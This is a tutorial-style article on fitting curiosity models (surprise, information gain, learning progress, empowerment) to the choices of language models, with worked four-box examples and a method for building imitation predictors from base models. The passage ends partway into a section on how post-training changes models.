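# Fitting computational curiosity models to the exploration of language models

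## What the two kinds of model claim

Computational models of curiosity are formulas that predict what a learner will look at, try or ask next. Psychologists fit them to people's choices, and machine-learning researchers have built them into artificial agents as rewards for exploring. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also choose what to explore. They are a new and awkward subject for these formulas because they learned to make such choices largely from text that people wrote.

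In an invented example, a language model is shown a list of four closed boxes and a record that A has been opened eight times, B four times, C twice and D never. It has no task and may open one box. An experimenter repeats this in many fresh conversations, and the language model opens D about seven times in ten. It may be seeking something that D offers more of than the other boxes, such as information. Or it may be continuing the text as a curious person would, because characters in human writing tend to open the box they have not yet tried.

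In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 alone for thirty hours each, without a goal, on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. One agent wondered whether a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the jumper's speed, compared such throws with throws from the ground at the same settings, and recorded the answer in its memory file. The designers had not known that their simulator allowed the trick. Five further agents, given a shorter prompt and no file telling them that they were "naturally curious" and easily bored, took up no clearly different range of activities, so that file may not explain why the first thirteen explored as they did.

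Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, since the island was new to the agents and they learned from it. This argument is much weaker against imitation, because a system that has learned how curious people generally behave could apply that pattern to an island it has never encountered.

### How a language model comes to choose

A language model's choice is a piece of text, so explaining the choice starts with how the language model produces text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the basic process. Training material consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In Barolo's example, "participants" might get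 8 per cent and "women" 6 per cent after "The study found that". To write, the language model picks a token, appends it and predicts again.

A base model is a language model that has had only this training in predicting text. Given the opening of a story about four boxes, it continues the story. Post-training is the later training, by examples and rewards, that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage of training for a family of open language models: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of initial text, then worked examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They also released the intermediate versions, so an experimenter could test the same model on the four boxes at each stage. These base models don't fit the definition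 exactly, because the later part of their training already included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare for post-training. Their output is therefore close to human writing but not a pure sample of it.

Post-training can add preferences that the base model hardly had. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training, in several families of language model. Other traits seem to come from the human text used in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) located an internal direction associated with the assistant character in two post-trained language models and pushed the corresponding base models along it. The base models then tended to complete sentences beginning "My job is to" in the voice of helpful human types.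 Neither study measured curiosity, so a preference for box D could come from either source.

The last step is sampling. If the answer is a single letter, the language model assigns a probability to each of A, B, C and D, and one letter is drawn at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. Each is raised to the power of one over the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose D has a probability of 0.70 and the other boxes 0.10 each at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, D rises to 0.94. At temperature 2 it falls to 0.47, and at temperature 0 the language model opens D every time. An observer who saw only the runs at temperature 0 might conclude that the language model is fixated on D. When a language model writes out reasoning before it answers, random draws during the reasoning also affect the choice,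 and the experimenter has to estimate the option probabilities by counting choices over repeated runs.

### Two ways of assigning probabilities to the same choices

A drive is an internal state or process that makes a system seek something for its own sake and that causes its choices. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Daniel Berlyne described curiosity in 1960 as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) summarises later experiments, which found that people and other animals seek information "as a good in itself", even when they can't use it.

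A drive-based model predicts choices with a formula that scores each option on a quantity the chooser is assumed to seek, such as information, surprise, learning progress or control over what happens next. An imitation predictor predicts a language model's choices from human text or human choices, without adding a curiosity term. The simplest version would count how often people open each box when given the same list.

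Scores are not yet probabilities. The usual bridge is the softmax rule:

P(option) = exp(weight × score of that option) ÷ sum of exp(weight × score) over all options

The crudest score is 1 for a box with no earlier openings and 0 for any other. With a weight of 2, the rule gives D a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 3), or 0.711, and each other box 0.096. A weight of 0 makes all four boxes equally likely, and a very large weight makes D all but certain. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) calls this weight the inverse temperature. For language models the name is almost literal, because if the rule describes a one-letter choice exactly, halving the sampling temperature doubles the fitted weight. A large fitted weight may therefore reflect the experimenter's settings as much as the language model itself.

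For the imitation predictor, suppose that 100 people see the same list and 60 open D, 20 open C and 10 each open A and B. The two predictors then look like this, next to a chooser with no preferences at all:

| Box | Earlier openings | Drive-based model (weight 2) | Imitation predictor | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.096 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
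| D | 0 | 0.711 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The standard measure for comparing the columns is log-likelihood, the sum of the logs of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices actually made. Higher (closer to zero) means a better fit. Suppose the language model opens D, D and A in three conversations. The drive-based model gets ln 0.711 + ln 0.711 + ln 0.096 = −3.02, the imitation predictor −3.32 and random choice −4.16. The drive-based model is slightly ahead, since it gave these three choices about 1.35 times the probability that the imitation predictor did. If the third choice had been C, the imitation predictor would have scored higher, with −2.63 against −3.02.

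Adding up log probabilities in this way assumes that the choices are independent, as *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* notes when it applies the formula to human decisions. Choices made in separate, fresh conversations are close to independent. Within one long conversation, every choice adds to the history, so each probability has to take the history so far into account.

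### Rival explanations

A language model may also open D for reasons that involve neither a drive nor a resemblance to curious people. Wilson and Collins warn against using strawmen as competing models and ask for equal effort in fitting them. Here, at least five competing models warrant that effort.

One is obedience. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six language models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but the same prompt described each of them as an agent "designed for continuous exploration". One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, set itself the objective to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which nearly repeats the prompt. Instructions also affect what people explore. In the experiment by Ten and colleagues, 382 participants chose freely among four guessing games, one of which was random and impossible to learn.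 Participants told to learn as much as possible for a test chose the impossible game 37 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those told to play whatever they liked.

Reward can also affect what a language model chooses. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) let language models choose between two tasks and added a sentence to one of them. Promising $1,000 for success made the models more likely to pick that task, and telling them that effort would be pointless made them strongly avoid it. If the record showed coins in boxes A to C, the language model might open box D to get coins.

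A language model's choices can also depend on the order in which options are listed. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose which of six potions to learn to brew, and compared them with 175 people. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to choose the potion at the top of the list. GPT-5 did not have this bias, and Qwen3 32B preferred later options. Box D is last, so a bias like Qwen3's would look like a preference for the unopened box unless the experimenter shuffled the order. Base models may have the same problem. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), base versions of Qwen3 reproduced human survey answers better than their post-trained counterparts did, but the 14-billion-parameter base model gave near-uniform answers, possibly because it had a stronger positional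 bias. An imitation predictor that relies on a base model with this bias would inherit it.

Repetition matters when choices are made in sequence. People in the potion game stayed with the same goal on 54 per cent of trials, and most of the language models did so more often. Wilson and Collins model this kind of repetition with a running tally of how often the chooser has recently taken each option. The tally goes through the softmax rule like any other score. It would fit well the choices of a language model that opened D once by chance and kept returning to it after it was no longer unfamiliar.

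Finally, random sampling can look like purposeful exploration. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents "explore stochastically", with temperature varying what comes out of a fixed set of probabilities, and that this variety is mistaken for inquiry. Ten random openings will cover all four boxes 78 per cent of the time. Random choice could not produce seven openings of D in every ten over a long series, but it could easily produce the broad coverage that a looser measure of curiosity would reward.

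### Prediction, computation and drive

Three questions are easily confused in this field. One is which model best predicts the choices, and comparing log-likelihoods can settle it, given enough choices and a fair set of competing models.

A good fit is only a clue to what computation produces the choices, because quite different processes can put D near 0.7. The network might estimate how much the record reveals about each box and favour the box it reveals least about. It might have learned from stories that the untouched object tends to come next. It might also do both, if predicting a curious person's next move involves working out what that person would find informative. The drive-based formula would then correctly describe part of the computation even though the language model was imitating. Telling these possibilities apart requires intervening on the network as well as observing it.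 One test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose is to remove the internal signal that supposedly favours informative actions and see whether the preference disappears.

For that computation to count as a drive, the definition requires that the system seek the thing for its own sake and that the seeking cause the choice. Some researchers require less. Nahum and colleagues define motivation through behaviour and conclude that language models "behave as if they do" have it, which would hold whether or not a drive caused the behaviour. What language models write about themselves does not help much either. One of Szeider's agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, defined curiosity in its notes as an "internal drive to reduce uncertainty by seeking new information", but a model without such a drive might write the same sentence after being trained on psychology textbooks.

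## Turning four theories of curiosity into predictions

The score in the first example is 1 for an unopened box and 0 for any other, but it leaves out what an unopened box is supposed to offer. Four theories each specify a quantity that a curious chooser may seek: outcomes it did not expect (surprise), knowledge of how the world works (information gain), improvement in its own predictions (learning progress) or control over what happens next (empowerment). The theories often predict the same choice, so comparing them requires a menu on which their predictions differ.

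Suppose the list also describes the contents of the boxes. Box A holds a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the same coin is there every time the box is opened. Box B holds a fair coin. Box C always shows the same card, which the list names. Opening box D always gives a choice of four new boxes, each leading to a different result. The record of earlier openings still gives only the counts (eight, four, two and none), so the chooser can't learn anything about A's coin from it.

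### Surprise, information gain and empowerment

The surprise of an outcome depends only on how probable the chooser thought it was:

surprise = −log₂ P(outcome)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Either result of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and a result with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 3.32 bits. The chooser doesn't yet know the outcome, so a box's score is its average surprise over the possible outcomes. A and B both score 1, because the chooser expects heads half the time from each. C and D score 0.

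*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early version of this idea. An artificial agent earns a reward whenever its world model, which predicts what will happen next, is wrong. As the model learns, its errors shrink, and the agent becomes "bored" with that situation and turns to another. Schmidhuber measured error as the distance between predicted and actual values. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithmic form, which puts surprise in the same unit as information gain.

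Information gain comes from statistics. Lindley introduced it in 1956 for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". In plain notation:

information gain = uncertainty about the world now − average uncertainty after seeing the outcome

Uncertainty here means entropy, the average surprise of learning the truth. With two equally likely coins, the uncertainty about box A starts at 1 bit. If the toss lands heads, the odds become 9 to 1 that A holds the heads-favouring coin, which leaves 0.469 bits. Tails leaves the same amount, with the odds reversed. The gain is therefore 0.531 bits. B scores 0 because another toss of a fair coin reveals nothing about the coin. C and D also score 0.

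Surprise can be calculated from the predicted probability of each outcome, but information gain requires a list of the ways the world might be, a prior probability for each, and the probability of each outcome in each of those worlds. A prediction of "50 per cent heads" is correct for both A and B, so it cannot distinguish them.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps their options open. The formula scores a situation:

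empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the chooser's actions and what it observes afterwards

Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different reachable results. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) interprets the formula in much the same way and notes that the value is zero if every action leads to the same next state. Four new boxes with four different results have a value of 2 bits. If two of the boxes led to the same result, the value would be 1.58 bits. If a mechanism opened one of the four at random, regardless of which one the chooser picked, the value would be zero. The calculation needs a model of what each action does, but no record of past choices.

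In the softmax rule, each option's score is the empowerment of the situation it leads to. A, B and C score 0 because they leave nothing further to choose, and D scores 2 bits. The empowerment formula also contains the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) warns against reading these probabilities as a forecast of behaviour, since they serve only to score the situation. D's score therefore does not predict which new box the chooser would open.

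Here are the scores in bits, with the choice probabilities from the softmax rule at a weight of 2 in brackets:

| Box | Contents | Surprise | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coin with a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of heads | 1 (0.44) | 0.531 (0.49) | 0 (0.02) |
| B | Fair coin | 1 (0.44) | 0 (0.17) | 0 (0.02) |
| C | Always the same card | 0 (0.06) | 0 (0.17) | 0 (0.02) |
| D | Choice of four new boxes | 0 (0.06) | 0 (0.17) | 2 (0.95) |

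The language model in the running example opened D about seven times in ten. With these box contents, neither surprise nor information gain can account for that at any positive weight, because no box scores lower than D on either quantity, so D's probability can't exceed 0.25. Empowerment produces 0.70 with a weight just under 1. The 0.95 in the table comes from the wider spread of the empowerment scores, so it isn't evidence for empowerment. Information gain would give A the same probability with a weight of about 7.5. Each model therefore needs its own weight when fitted.

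The scores also account for only one step. If the four new boxes held unknown coins, a chooser who planned two steps ahead would have reason to open D for information, and that choice would be harder to distinguish from one driven by empowerment. An experimenter who wants to separate the two should state what the new boxes contain.

Empowerment is also not obviously a theory of curiosity. Salge and colleagues write that it isn't designed for exploring, and that an agent seeking it can be satisfied with a situation it knows little about. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) placed simulated agents on a grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most over 10,000 steps, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started. Researchers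 still test empowerment as an account of human exploration, notably in the game Little Alchemy 2, where some elements allow many more combinations than others.

### Learning progress needs a history

Learning progress looks backwards:

learning progress = average loss on earlier predictions − average loss on recent predictions

Loss can be surprise, another measure of error or the rate of failure. The formula needs a history of predictions and outcomes for each option, and a definition of which periods count as "earlier" and "recent". *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) uses this idea in a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which steers a robot towards activities in which its predictions are improving.

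Schmidhuber had proposed a similar idea in 1991 to fix a flaw in rewarding prediction error. In a partly random world, an agent rewarded for its errors can keep earning rewards from the random parts without learning anything. He proposed rewarding the expected improvement of the agent's world model instead. In a simulated world of 100 states with partly random reactions, the new agent's errors about the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

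In the original menu the formula has nothing to work on, since the record contains no outcomes. Now let the chooser open A until its bias is clear, say 0.9 for heads. The average loss on A has fallen from 1 bit to 0.469, which is the surprise that remains when someone knows the coin and still can't tell how it will land. The scores change as follows, again with choice probabilities at a weight of 2:

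| Box | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.469 (0.21) | 0.531 (0.49) | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0.02) |
| B | 1 (0.62) | 0 (0.17) | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0.02) |
| C | 0 (0.08) | 0 (0.17) | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0.02) |
| D | 0 (0.08) | 0 (0.17) | 0 (0.25) | 2 (0.95) |

A chooser guided by surprise would now pick the fair coin. Information gain is zero for every option, so a chooser guided by it alone would pick at random. A chooser guided by learning progress would still pick A because its predictions there improved recently, even though there is nothing left to learn. A's learning progress score also drops to zero once both the earlier and the recent predictions were made after the bias became clear.

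A single toss can make it look as if knowledge worsens predictions. If A lands tails, a chooser who knows the coin loses 3.32 bits, while an ignorant one would have lost 1. Averaging over many tosses removes the problem. Hou, An and Du (2025) similarly prove in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that an artificial agent's progress, measured against one particular earlier model, can be negative while its information gain is positive. Their system therefore trains a second network to estimate the earlier model's average error.

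A deployed language model's weights normally stay the same between choices, so it can make progress only within the text of the conversation. If an experimenter starts a new conversation for every choice, the record must include the earlier predictions and outcomes, or learning progress predicts nothing.

### Why noise matters

Elmoznino and colleagues prove an identity that connects two of the scores:

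expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

Expected surprise is the sum of expected information gain and irreducible noise, which is the average surprise that would remain if the chooser knew exactly how the world works. For box A in the original menu, 1 = 0.531 + 0.469. For B, 1 = 0 + 1. For C and D, every term is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so the outcome reveals as much about the world as the world would reveal about the outcome. That amount is the current uncertainty about the outcome (the expected surprise) minus the uncertainty that would remain if the chooser knew the world (the noise).

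If outcomes have no noise, the last term is zero and the two scores are equal. Suppose A held either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin, and B were not an option. Surprise and information gain would then both give A 1 bit and the other boxes 0, so a chooser seeking surprise could not be distinguished from one seeking information, however many choices were recorded. The same happens if every option is equally noisy, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A menu meant to distinguish the two models therefore needs options that differ in noise.

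Experiments by Elmoznino and colleagues illustrate the identity with and without noise. They trained agents to play Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret code from feedback on each guess. In the noiseless game, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as agents trained directly on the task. In a second version, one colour in each game scrambled the feedback at random, and agents rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing. In another task, agents measured an unknown function on a checkerboard of noisy and quiet tiles. Rewarding surprise led them to the noisy tiles, and their knowledge of the function got worse as training went on.

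Researchers call this the noisy television problem. An agent that seeks surprise will keep watching a screen full of static because it can never predict the next picture. Box B is a simple version of this television. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button. The boxes are closer to the second case, because nothing random happens until the chooser opens A or B.

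One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a small network to predict how much error will remain on each kind of event after the world model has finished learning, and rewards only the error above that estimate. Fixing the estimate at zero gives Schmidhuber's reward for error, and setting it to the error left after one round of learning gives a reward for improvement. The paper measures error as a distance. If error were measured as surprise instead, and the noise estimate were perfect, the identity implies that the average excess would exactly equal the information gain.

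### Counting openings as a shortcut

Much work on exploration avoids these calculations by using an uncertainty bonus, a score that is higher for options tried less often. A common form is 1 ÷ √(openings + 1). The bonus is a reasonable substitute when options differ only in how often the chooser has tried them, because the chooser then has the most left to learn about the least-tried option.

The stand-in fails badly in the four-box menu. With 8, 4, 2 and 0 earlier openings, the bonuses for boxes A to D are 0.33, 0.45, 0.58 and 1, and a weight of 2 turns them into probabilities of 0.13, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.49. Box A gets the lowest probability, although it is the only box that offers any information. Box D gets the highest, and a weight of about 3.7 would raise it to match the seven openings in ten. A study that used this bonus to measure information seeking would therefore conclude that the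 language model seeks information, even though D offers none.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which maximizing any of three scores leads an agent to skip an informative inspection. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses whether to inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximizes a count-based bonus, surprise or empowerment skips the inspection. Empowerment favours keeping the display on because pressing buttons changes the digit it shows.

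An agent that passes up the only informative action may still be maximising something that researchers have called curiosity. Such a choice can rule out a particular formula for curiosity, but it isn't enough to conclude that the agent is not curious.

### When the best target is only moderately uncertain

Models that use uncertainty bonuses treat the least familiar option as the most attractive. Psychologists have often found a different pattern. For example, people tend to be most curious about a trivia question when they are moderately confident of the answer. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that either pattern can be sensible, depending on what the chooser will need to know later.

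In their model, a learner wants to respond correctly to whatever comes up in future. Confidence about an option rises with exposure, quickly at first and then more slowly: confidence = 1 − e^(−γh), where h is the number of earlier encounters and γ is the learning rate. The value of the learner's knowledge is the sum, over all options, of the confidence multiplied by p, the chance that the option comes up again. Curiosity about an option is the rate at which this value would rise with more exposure to it:

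curiosity = p × γ × e^(−γh)

If p is unrelated to past exposure, the formula gives the highest value to the option the learner has met least. If options the learner has met often are more likely to return, p grows with h, and the peak moves to h = 1/γ, where confidence is about 63 per cent. In that case, an option the learner has never met is not worth studying, because it will probably never matter.

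We can see the switch in the record of openings if we assume that the boxes differ only in how often they have been opened. With γ at 0.5 and every box equally likely to return, the relative scores are 0.02 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.37 for C and 1 for D, so D is the best choice. If each box's chance of returning is instead proportional to its past openings, the scores become 0.15, 0.54, 0.74 and 0, and the best choice is C, even though the chooser has not changed.

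Dubey and Griffiths tested this on 253 people, who could reveal the answer to each of 40 trivia questions by waiting ten seconds. They knew that ten of the questions would return later and that each correct answer would earn a small bonus. Some were told that the ten would be drawn at random, and they tended to reveal the answers they were least sure of. Others were told that questions they felt confident about were more likely to return, and they mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about. In a second experiment, participants practised three games before a paid round. They used most of their guesses on the game of medium difficulty, but switched to the hardest if they had practised more beforehand or knew that it had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in the paid round.

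These participants had money at stake, and Dubey and Griffiths deliberately leave open whether the motive for seeking information is internal or external. A good fit by their formula would therefore be weak evidence of a drive, since the formula describes someone who wants knowledge for later use. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, connect this theory to learning progress. In both theories, learners spend their limited time where it adds most to their overall knowledge, which can lead them to prefer moderate uncertainty. In an experiment with a language model, the prompt should state whether the same boxes will come up again. Otherwise the model may respond as if either were true, and the formula predicts opposite choices in the two cases.

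### What an in-context learner can compute

Language models can learn from the text they are given without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a record of ten heads from box A, a capable model will predict another head. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether such a learner's predictions are enough to calculate information gain or learning progress. The answer depends on whether each outcome affects the next.

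Take first the case in which it doesn't. Opening A produces heads or tails according to the coin, and the result has no effect on later tosses. Two forms of learning progress are then computable from predictions alone:

- The classic form asks how much better the learner would predict the outcome it has just seen, now that it has seen it. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, an ideal learner gives heads 0.82 on the next toss. The improvement is log₂(0.82 ÷ 0.5), or 0.714 bits.
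- The second form, which Elmoznino and colleagues introduce, asks how much the first outcome helps to predict later ones. The experimenter compares predictions made with the outcome in the record and with the outcome hidden. If there is only one later toss, the average improvement is 0.320 bits.

The true information gain, 0.531, lies between the two. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such settings the classic form is never too low on average and the second is never too high. The second also approaches the true value as the number of later observations grows.

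When outcomes do affect what comes next, as when opening D changes which boxes are available, the classic form can no longer be computed from predictions. It requires knowing what the learner, with its updated beliefs, would have predicted in an earlier situation, and there is no general way to get that from a sequence model. The second form can still be computed but has an error, because an outcome can help to predict the next one by causing it, without revealing anything about how the world works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no formula using a finite number of the learner's predictions gives the correct information gain in every noisy environment of this kind.

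These limits apply to what an outsider can calculate from a learner's predictions. A network could represent its own learning progress internally, and Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that its hidden states might contain such quantities. Their proofs also assume a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly. They approximated such a learner in their experiments by training small networks on the same kinds of task, but warn that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated by that standard. The bounds of 0.320 and 0.714 may therefore not hold for a chatbot's predictions.

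### Whose beliefs to use

All the scores for the menu assume that the chooser believes what the list says and draws the right conclusions. Designers of artificial agents can check this easily because they can read the agent's beliefs directly. Mantiuk and colleagues, for example, calculated every reward from the agent's own model of the grid. Salge and colleagues likewise describe the empowerment an agent calculates as an approximation that a poor world model can skew. With a language model, the experimenter has to decide where the beliefs come from, which is probably the hardest choice in the procedure.

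The simplest option is an ideal observer, a program that starts from the stated probabilities and updates them correctly. Its scores are the ones in the tables. They are easy to reproduce and don't depend on the language model, so they don't account for any mistakes it may have made in reading the list or calculating.

Another approach is to ask the language model for the chance that A will show heads, in a separate conversation with the same list. One such question per outcome is enough to calculate surprise. Information gain also requires a hypothetical question, such as what the chance would be after one head. A language model that understands the list should answer this second question with about 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B, and the difference distinguishes a coin worth learning about from noise. But the language model may work out its answer only when asked, in which case the answer played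 no part in its choice. Asking in the same conversation is worse, because the question could draw the model's attention to A.

The experimenter can also read token probabilities, for example by adding "Box A shows" to the list and comparing the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. This requires no question, and repeating it with hypothetical outcomes in the record takes little compute. However, these are probabilities of text, which may not match the language model's beliefs about the coin. Writers may mention heads more often than tails whatever the coin, and post-training or a small change of wording can shift the probabilities. If the model reasons at length before choosing, its final beliefs may also differ from those that its first-word probabilities suggest.

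A curious chooser can look incurious if the experimenter is wrong about its beliefs. Suppose a language model chooses by information gain, with a weight of 2, but treats the question of A's coin as settled after eight earlier openings. Under that belief, no box offers any information, so the model opens each one a quarter of the time. An experimenter using the ideal observer's scores would fit a weight of zero and report no curiosity.

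If the language model instead mixes up the labels of A and B, it opens B 49 per cent of the time and A only 17 per cent. If the choices are scored with the ideal observer's beliefs, information gain at a weight of 2 gets an average log-likelihood of −1.59 per choice, worse than the −1.39 of random choice. The best-fitting weight is about −0.9, as though the language model were avoiding information. Fitting the same choices with the language model's actual beliefs would give a weight of 2.

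Wrong beliefs also distort surprise. Elmoznino and colleagues show that a predictor's errors add a third term to the identity, which makes poorly predicted options look more rewarding than they are. If a language model gives A a 90 per cent chance of heads when the list supports only 50 per cent, its average surprise on opening A is 1.74 bits instead of 1. The extra 0.74 bits measure the error in the prediction, rather than noise or information about the coin.

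An experimenter who is free to assume any beliefs can make any choice look curious, even a preference for box C, by assuming that the language model doubted the card. The beliefs should therefore come from a source other than the choices they are meant to explain. A sensible approach is to elicit them in separate conversations, fix them before fitting anything, and also report the fit with the ideal observer's beliefs. If information gain fits well with the elicited beliefs and badly with the ideal ones, the language model may be curious but confused about the boxes. If it fits badly with both, information gain is a poor account of the choices, unless the language model acted on beliefs other than the ones it reported.

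## Building a predictor from human text

An experimenter can build an imitation predictor from word statistics, a base model, a language model trained on human choices, or a count of those choices. These options differ in how accurately they predict what a person would do with the list of boxes.

### Four candidates

The weakest candidates use only the wording of the descriptions. A word-frequency score ranks the boxes by how common the words in their descriptions are. A word-similarity score ranks them by how similar their descriptions are in meaning to a phrase such as "something interesting". Either would detect a language model's preference for familiar or exciting wording, but both ignore the situation being described. Boxes A and B each hold a coin, so they get nearly the same score, although a person might care that only A's coin is a mystery.

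A base model reads the whole list and assigns each box a probability of coming next. Of the candidates, this one most closely matches the claim under test, that the subject (the language model whose choices need explaining) continues text as a person would have written it. Its main weakness is that it predicts writing, and people in stories may open mysterious boxes more eagerly than people in real life. The subject's own base model is the best choice, but it isn't always available. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) covers only models with published weights for this reason. If the subject is a commercial model such as Claude, the experimenter has to use another developer's base model, and differences between the two models' training text may look like effects of post-training.

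Fine-tuning a base model, or training it further on a narrower set of data, can turn it into a predictor of what people do in experiments. This corrects for the difference between fictional characters and real participants. The predictor's performance on a new task depends on how closely that task resembles the experiments in the training data.

The most direct predictor counts what people choose when they get the same list. In the first example, which gave only the numbers of earlier openings, 60 out of 100 people opened D, a share with a standard error of about five percentage points. If nobody had opened C, the predictor would give C a probability of zero, and a single opening of C by the subject would make the log-likelihood minus infinity. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this. For long sequences of choices, the predictor has to be a model instead of a count, because each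 participant soon has a history that nobody else shares. In the multi-round games that Shapira and colleagues studied, every decision had its own history, so there was only one human choice to compare with each prediction.

### Scoring the boxes with a base model

The base-model predictor takes five steps.

1. **Use the same transcript.** The base model reads the text that the subject read, followed by the start of an answer, such as "I open box". Without such a cue, it may continue with something other than a choice. When Shapira and colleagues replaced a structured answer field with a looser ending, the total probability on valid answers fell from about 90 per cent to below 10. The markers that separate turns in a chat are usually best left out. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, predicted human responses best without them,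 even with models trained to expect them.
2. **Score each option's wording.** If an answer has several tokens, add up the logs of their probabilities, each calculated with the earlier tokens in place.
3. **Correct for length.** Long phrases get low probabilities because every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Suppose "the coin" has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, while "the four new boxes" has four, with 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.10 and 0.025, but the averages per token (geometric means) are 0.32 and 0.40, so the correction reverses the ranking. Another method divides each phrase's probability by its probability after a neutral text. The experimenter should choose a method before seeing the subject's choices, or avoid the problem by asking for a single letter.
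4. **Normalise.** Divide each option's probability by the total for all the options. A low total is a warning that the base model wasn't really answering the question. Shapira and colleagues excluded any pair of models in which either put less than 80 per cent of its probability on valid answers, on average.
5. **Average over orders and labels.** Repeat the procedure with the boxes in different positions and with different letters, and average the results.

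In the invented example, the list describes the contents of the boxes, and the base model has to answer with one letter. With the boxes in their original order, the model gives them raw probabilities of 0.495, 0.162, 0.090 and 0.153. Dividing these by their total, 0.90, gives the first row below. The other rows show the results for rotated orders. In every row, "A" means the box with the unknown coin, whatever letter it carried, and the figures are already averages over letters.

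| Order on the list | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B, C, D, A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| D, A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.20** | **0.15** | **0.25** |

The last row is the imitation predictor for this menu. The box at the top of the list gets 0.36 on average and the bottom one gets 0.175, so using only the original order would have made the prediction for A too high. Averaging is right if the subject also saw the boxes in shuffled orders. If the subject saw only one order, averaging removes a bias that the subject may share, and the experimenter should let every competing model include a preference for position.

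Describing the person whose choice the base model should predict may not improve the prediction. Binz and colleagues opened each transcript with an interview that gave the participant's age, nationality, education and similar details, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individual people.

### How far post-training moves a model from people

A base model shows roughly what the subject would have done before post-training. Two studies from 2026 tested whether base models or their post-trained versions predict people better, and the results indicate how much post-training usually changes.

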